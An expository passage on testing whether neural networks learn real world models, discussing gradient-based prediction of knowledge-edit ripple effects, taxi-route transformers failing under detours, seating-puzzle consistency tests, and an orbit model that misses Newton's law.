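Chen and colleagues checked whether the gradients of weather networks predicted the response to changes of realistic size. A similar check for language models concerns how an edit to fact A affects fact B. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the model's losses on the two facts and $\theta$ its parameters. A training step of size $\eta$ on fact A changes the loss on fact B by

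$$L_B(\theta-\eta\nabla L_A)-L_B(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla L_B.$$

Training the model on A should also teach it B if the two gradients point in similar directions, but should hardly change B if they are at right angles.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that the cosine similarity between the gradients for an edited fact and a related fact is a strong indicator of whether the edit will spread to the related fact. But according to *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), this similarity correlates poorly with ripple effects between different subject areas. A measure based on the model's internal representations improved the rank correlation with ripple effects by an average of 62%.

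The poor correlation isn't very surprising, because the formula describes a small step along one gradient, while a method like ROME makes a larger change in a different direction. Even a perfect prediction would describe only the model.

Checking a gradient with respect to the prompt is possible but awkward. The model converts "3" and "5" to vectors, so a researcher can use the gradient at one to estimate the effect of substituting the other. But the substitution is a large jump, and the points between the two vectors don't correspond to any text.

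### Taxi directions with detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. Each training text contained a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". The training texts did not include the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one model on the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi journeys, another on shortest routes calculated with distances altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

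The shortest-route model did very well on ordinary measures. Almost all the turns it proposed were legal, a probe could identify the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible.

The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one that left a route to the destination. The table shows how often the model still produced a valid route.

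| Training data | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, most routes have none. The shortest-route model's training routes averaged about 38 turns, and roughly 32% of routes of that length would include at least one detour. The model failed on 31% of routes. This calculation is rough because routes vary in length, but it suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail.

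Journeys that go the wrong way and then recover are unlike those the model was trained on, so its failures on them are weak evidence about how it handles ordinary routes. The failures do count against its having learned a usable map, because a driver with a map needs only the present position and the destination to find a route.

Vafa and colleagues also tested pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. They generated 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the model gave every turn in them a probability of at least 1% after the other route. The two models trained on shortest routes passed in 10% and 5% of cases, and the model trained on random walks passed in 50%.

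The test is very strict because thirty continuations of 40 turns contain 1,200 turns, so a model with a mismatch at about one turn in 1,700 would fail half the time. The random-walk model had a perfect score when the researchers compared only the next turn. Its 50% score on the longer continuations is compatible with a map that is nearly right almost everywhere, though small errors can still add up over a long route.

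Another experiment is closer to checking the balance between wind and pressure. The researchers reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes. To fit the routes together, they had to include streets that were labelled north-west but headed east, and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the distortions in the model's map.

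The researchers also tested eight large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" implies the same arrangement as "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3", so a model should judge any further statement the same way after either. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed this consistency test only 21% of the time. Again, the score exaggerates the problem, because passing required matching judgments on all five further statements. A model that judged 90% of statements correctly, with independent errors, would pass only about 37% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't describe current ones. The puzzle is still a good template for such tests, because a program can list every arrangement that fits the statements.

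### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F \propto \frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

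where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the Sun and the planet and $r$ is the distance between them.

Researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to describe its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The same program found Newton's law every time from the outputs of a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

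The comparison favours that predictor in one respect, because a light planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit and the transformer could learn little about $m_2$ from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two true force values from every test system in the training data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion gives more information about the masses, and still didn't recover the law.

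A larger uncertainty is whether fine-tuning shows what the original network computed. Fine-tuning tests how easily the model learns a new task, and it changes the model in the process. The original network might have used something like gravitational acceleration to predict orbits, but in a form that the new task didn't bring out.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions with ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor. The test was very small, covering only five solar systems, and the models date from early 2025.

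Changing the orbit would be closer to the weather experiments. If a planet on a circular orbit suddenly speeds up by 10%, then under Newton's laws it moves onto an ellipse whose average radius is 27% larger, and its year becomes 42% longer. A model that uses the planet's present motion should follow the new ellipse, while one that fits a curve to all the earlier positions would probably drift between the old orbit and the new one. The simulator that produced the training data could compute the correct position at every step.

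Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, give a reason to expect such a difference. They trained small transformers on simplified orbits and varied how many past positions each could use. With only two positions, a linear probe could read the gravitational force almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.999$) but the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, the figures were almost reversed. The models with more positions also predicted better, even though they represented force less precisely. The probes show only what information the models contain. Suddenly changing the orbiting body's speed would test whether the models use it.

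### Where the tests work and where they do not

A weather model can be tested with disturbances of increasing size, such as warming the sea by 0.1 K and then by 1 K. Tokens are discrete, and replacing "river" with "road" is neither a smaller nor a larger change than replacing it with "bridge". Running the same kind of test on a language model therefore requires a numerical quantity to vary, such as the numbers in a program or the share of turns with a detour.

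The vectors for neighbouring number tokens are unrelated when training begins, and Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied cyclone features) attribute part of the orbit model's failure to this. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals with a separate vector for each, and after training a linear readout of position from those vectors had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Using fewer intervals gave a better spatial map, and feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers removed the need to learn one. A language model's response to small numerical changes could be similarly uneven, which is a good reason to test many values instead of one.

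Text often leaves out much of the situation it describes. The opening of a story omits nearly everything about its world, although a program contains everything that determines its result. When facts are missing, the right response is a range of possibilities, as it was for the Lorenz 96 networks that received only the slow variables. An experimenter can supply the missing facts, which may give away the answer, or ask only about consequences that don't depend on those facts.

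The hardest obstacle is that language has no equations of motion to check a model's response against. A researcher can still check for contradictions. If the researcher changes a character from a nurse to a pilot in the first line of a story, a later mention of her patients needs explaining. The researcher could also ask many people short questions about both versions and use their answers as a partial reference. This would test whether the model responds as readers do, which isn't the same as responding correctly.

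The tests are feasible now for programs, board games, mazes, street maps, closed logic puzzles, formal mathematics and simple mechanics. They are partly feasible for family relations, geography and dates, where some consequences follow strictly and others only usually. For tone, plot, persuasion or alternative history, researchers have no independent answer against which to score the size of a model's response.
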